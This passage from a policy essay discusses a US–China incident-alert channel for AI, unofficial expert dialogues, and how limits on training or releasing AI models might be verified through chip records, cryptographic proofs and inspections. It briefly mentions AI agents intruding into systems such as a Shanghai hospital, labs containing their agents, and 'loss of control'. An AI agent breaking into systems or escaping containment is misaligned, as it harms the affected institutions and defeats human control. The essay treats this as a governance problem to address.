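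Better equipment would not have changed that refusal. Chinese officials have often withdrawn military contact when Washington offends them. They suspended several military talks in August 2022, for example, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They have also worried that crisis lines make American forces feel safer operating close to China. They have less reason to object to an AI channel, because a warning about an agent in a Shanghai hospital would not make American patrols near China feel safer.

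Either government could still switch off the channel. It would be more likely to survive if the agreement required duty officers to acknowledge every message, without committing their governments to a reply. Routine tests would help too, since a missed one would reveal a problem before a crisis did. Keeping the technicians' line separate from the trade talks would also let He Lifeng cancel a meeting with Bessent over chips without cutting off the people who report break-ins.

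### What unofficial talks have produced

Experts in Track II dialogues have already done some of the preparation. The Brookings–Tsinghua project has published an interim report, and each side has issued three studies of AI terms, according to CISS. The studies are useful partly because they reveal gaps, such as the lack of an established Chinese definition of loss of control. An official who had read them would know to explain that phrase when using it in an alert.

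Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together Western and Chinese scientists and has issued several joint statements. Bucknall and colleagues note that participants at a meeting in Venice identified verification as a possible subject for cooperation. Their support for the idea is not entirely independent, because Saad Siddiqui, one of the paper's two lead authors, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues.

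Unofficial visits can also prepare for summits. Before Trump's visit in May, American experts travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to test ideas and look for common ground, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. Around that time, AI Safety in China collected proposals from Chinese experts, including incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. Both governments agreed to an incident channel four months later. Experts may have influenced that decision, but officials could also have reached it on their own after the July break-in.

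The glossaries and joint statements are not binding, and experts cannot make a ministry respond. Chan, who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua project, said at the Brookings event that the official dialogue mattered because it showed approval "from the top in China". The experts' work is most useful once that approval exists and officials need a draft quickly.

### What can go ahead without verification

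The two governments can agree on definitions, exchange test methods and send each other alerts without inspections. If an American laboratory shares how it contains its AI agents and China ignores the advice, the United States is no worse off. Sheehan argues that technical exchanges can improve safety practices without committing either side to restraint.

Alerts require some trust, because the sender could lie or stay silent. But the receiver doesn't give up any defences by accepting them, and it can check them against its own network records. A few false alerts would discredit the channel, which gives both governments some reason to be honest.

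A limit on training or release is different because the side that keeps its word may fall behind the side that cheats. If the US government made its companies wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, it would want to know that Chinese companies were waiting too. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore told Zaobao that restraints should depend on what a model can do, not on where it comes from, and that both sides should accept independent verification.

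A limit on release is easier to check. If Beijing promised that Chinese companies would not publish the weights of models with a certain level of hacking ability, American testers could download any new release and measure that ability within days. But by then a violation could not be undone, and the testers would have nothing to download if a company gave the weights privately to an army.

Limits on training require someone to look inside data centres. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in training, so 30,000 chips would need a little over three months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. That many chips are hard to hide in one place. They would be much harder to find if they were spread over 40 sites of 750 each, though the training would also be slower and more difficult to run.

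### How far verification has come

Most of the verification methods that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed were immature as of April 2025. The researchers define verification narrowly, as checking a claim that someone has already made. For example, an inspector might confirm that a company trained a model on a particular set of data, without trying to discover what else was in the model. Such narrow checks are useful between rivals because each can decide in advance what the other will learn.

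The Open Skies Treaty worked on this principle. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The treaty also shows that such agreements may not last, since the United States left in 2020 and Russia followed a year later.

For AI, researchers have proposed several approaches:

- Chips or data centres could record how much computing power a company used for training. This work is at an early stage, and the records would have to survive physical tampering. Inspectors could also make spot checks on shipments of chips.
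- Cryptographic proofs could let a company show that an audit was accurate, or that it used certain training data, without handing over the model. Researchers have published early versions.
- Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. Engineers have used it on ordinary software for decades, but it can't yet cope with language models or agents that deal with people.
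- Watermarks and signed records can identify AI-generated images. This is further along than the other methods, and it does nothing to check a limit on training.

The chip records would probably reveal little about how to build a better model, but they could expose other secrets. An American inspector counting chips in a Chinese data centre might find smuggled ones, which would interest the Commerce Department. A Chinese inspector at a data centre in Texas would see how an American company protects its buildings. Beijing is unlikely to let inspectors in if it expects the US to use their findings to design new export controls.

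Developing the tools together would make both countries more willing to trust them, but one country could also hide a way to cheat in them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a small cluster of ordinary chips that neither country considers secret. One team would train a model on it, and the other would try to work out whether the first had exceeded an agreed limit.

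James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, said at the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate. These are good reasons to put off negotiating a training limit, but not to postpone research on how to verify one. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Disputes over how to measure the explosions helped delay its entry into force until 1990, two years after scientists from each country had measured a test at the other's site.
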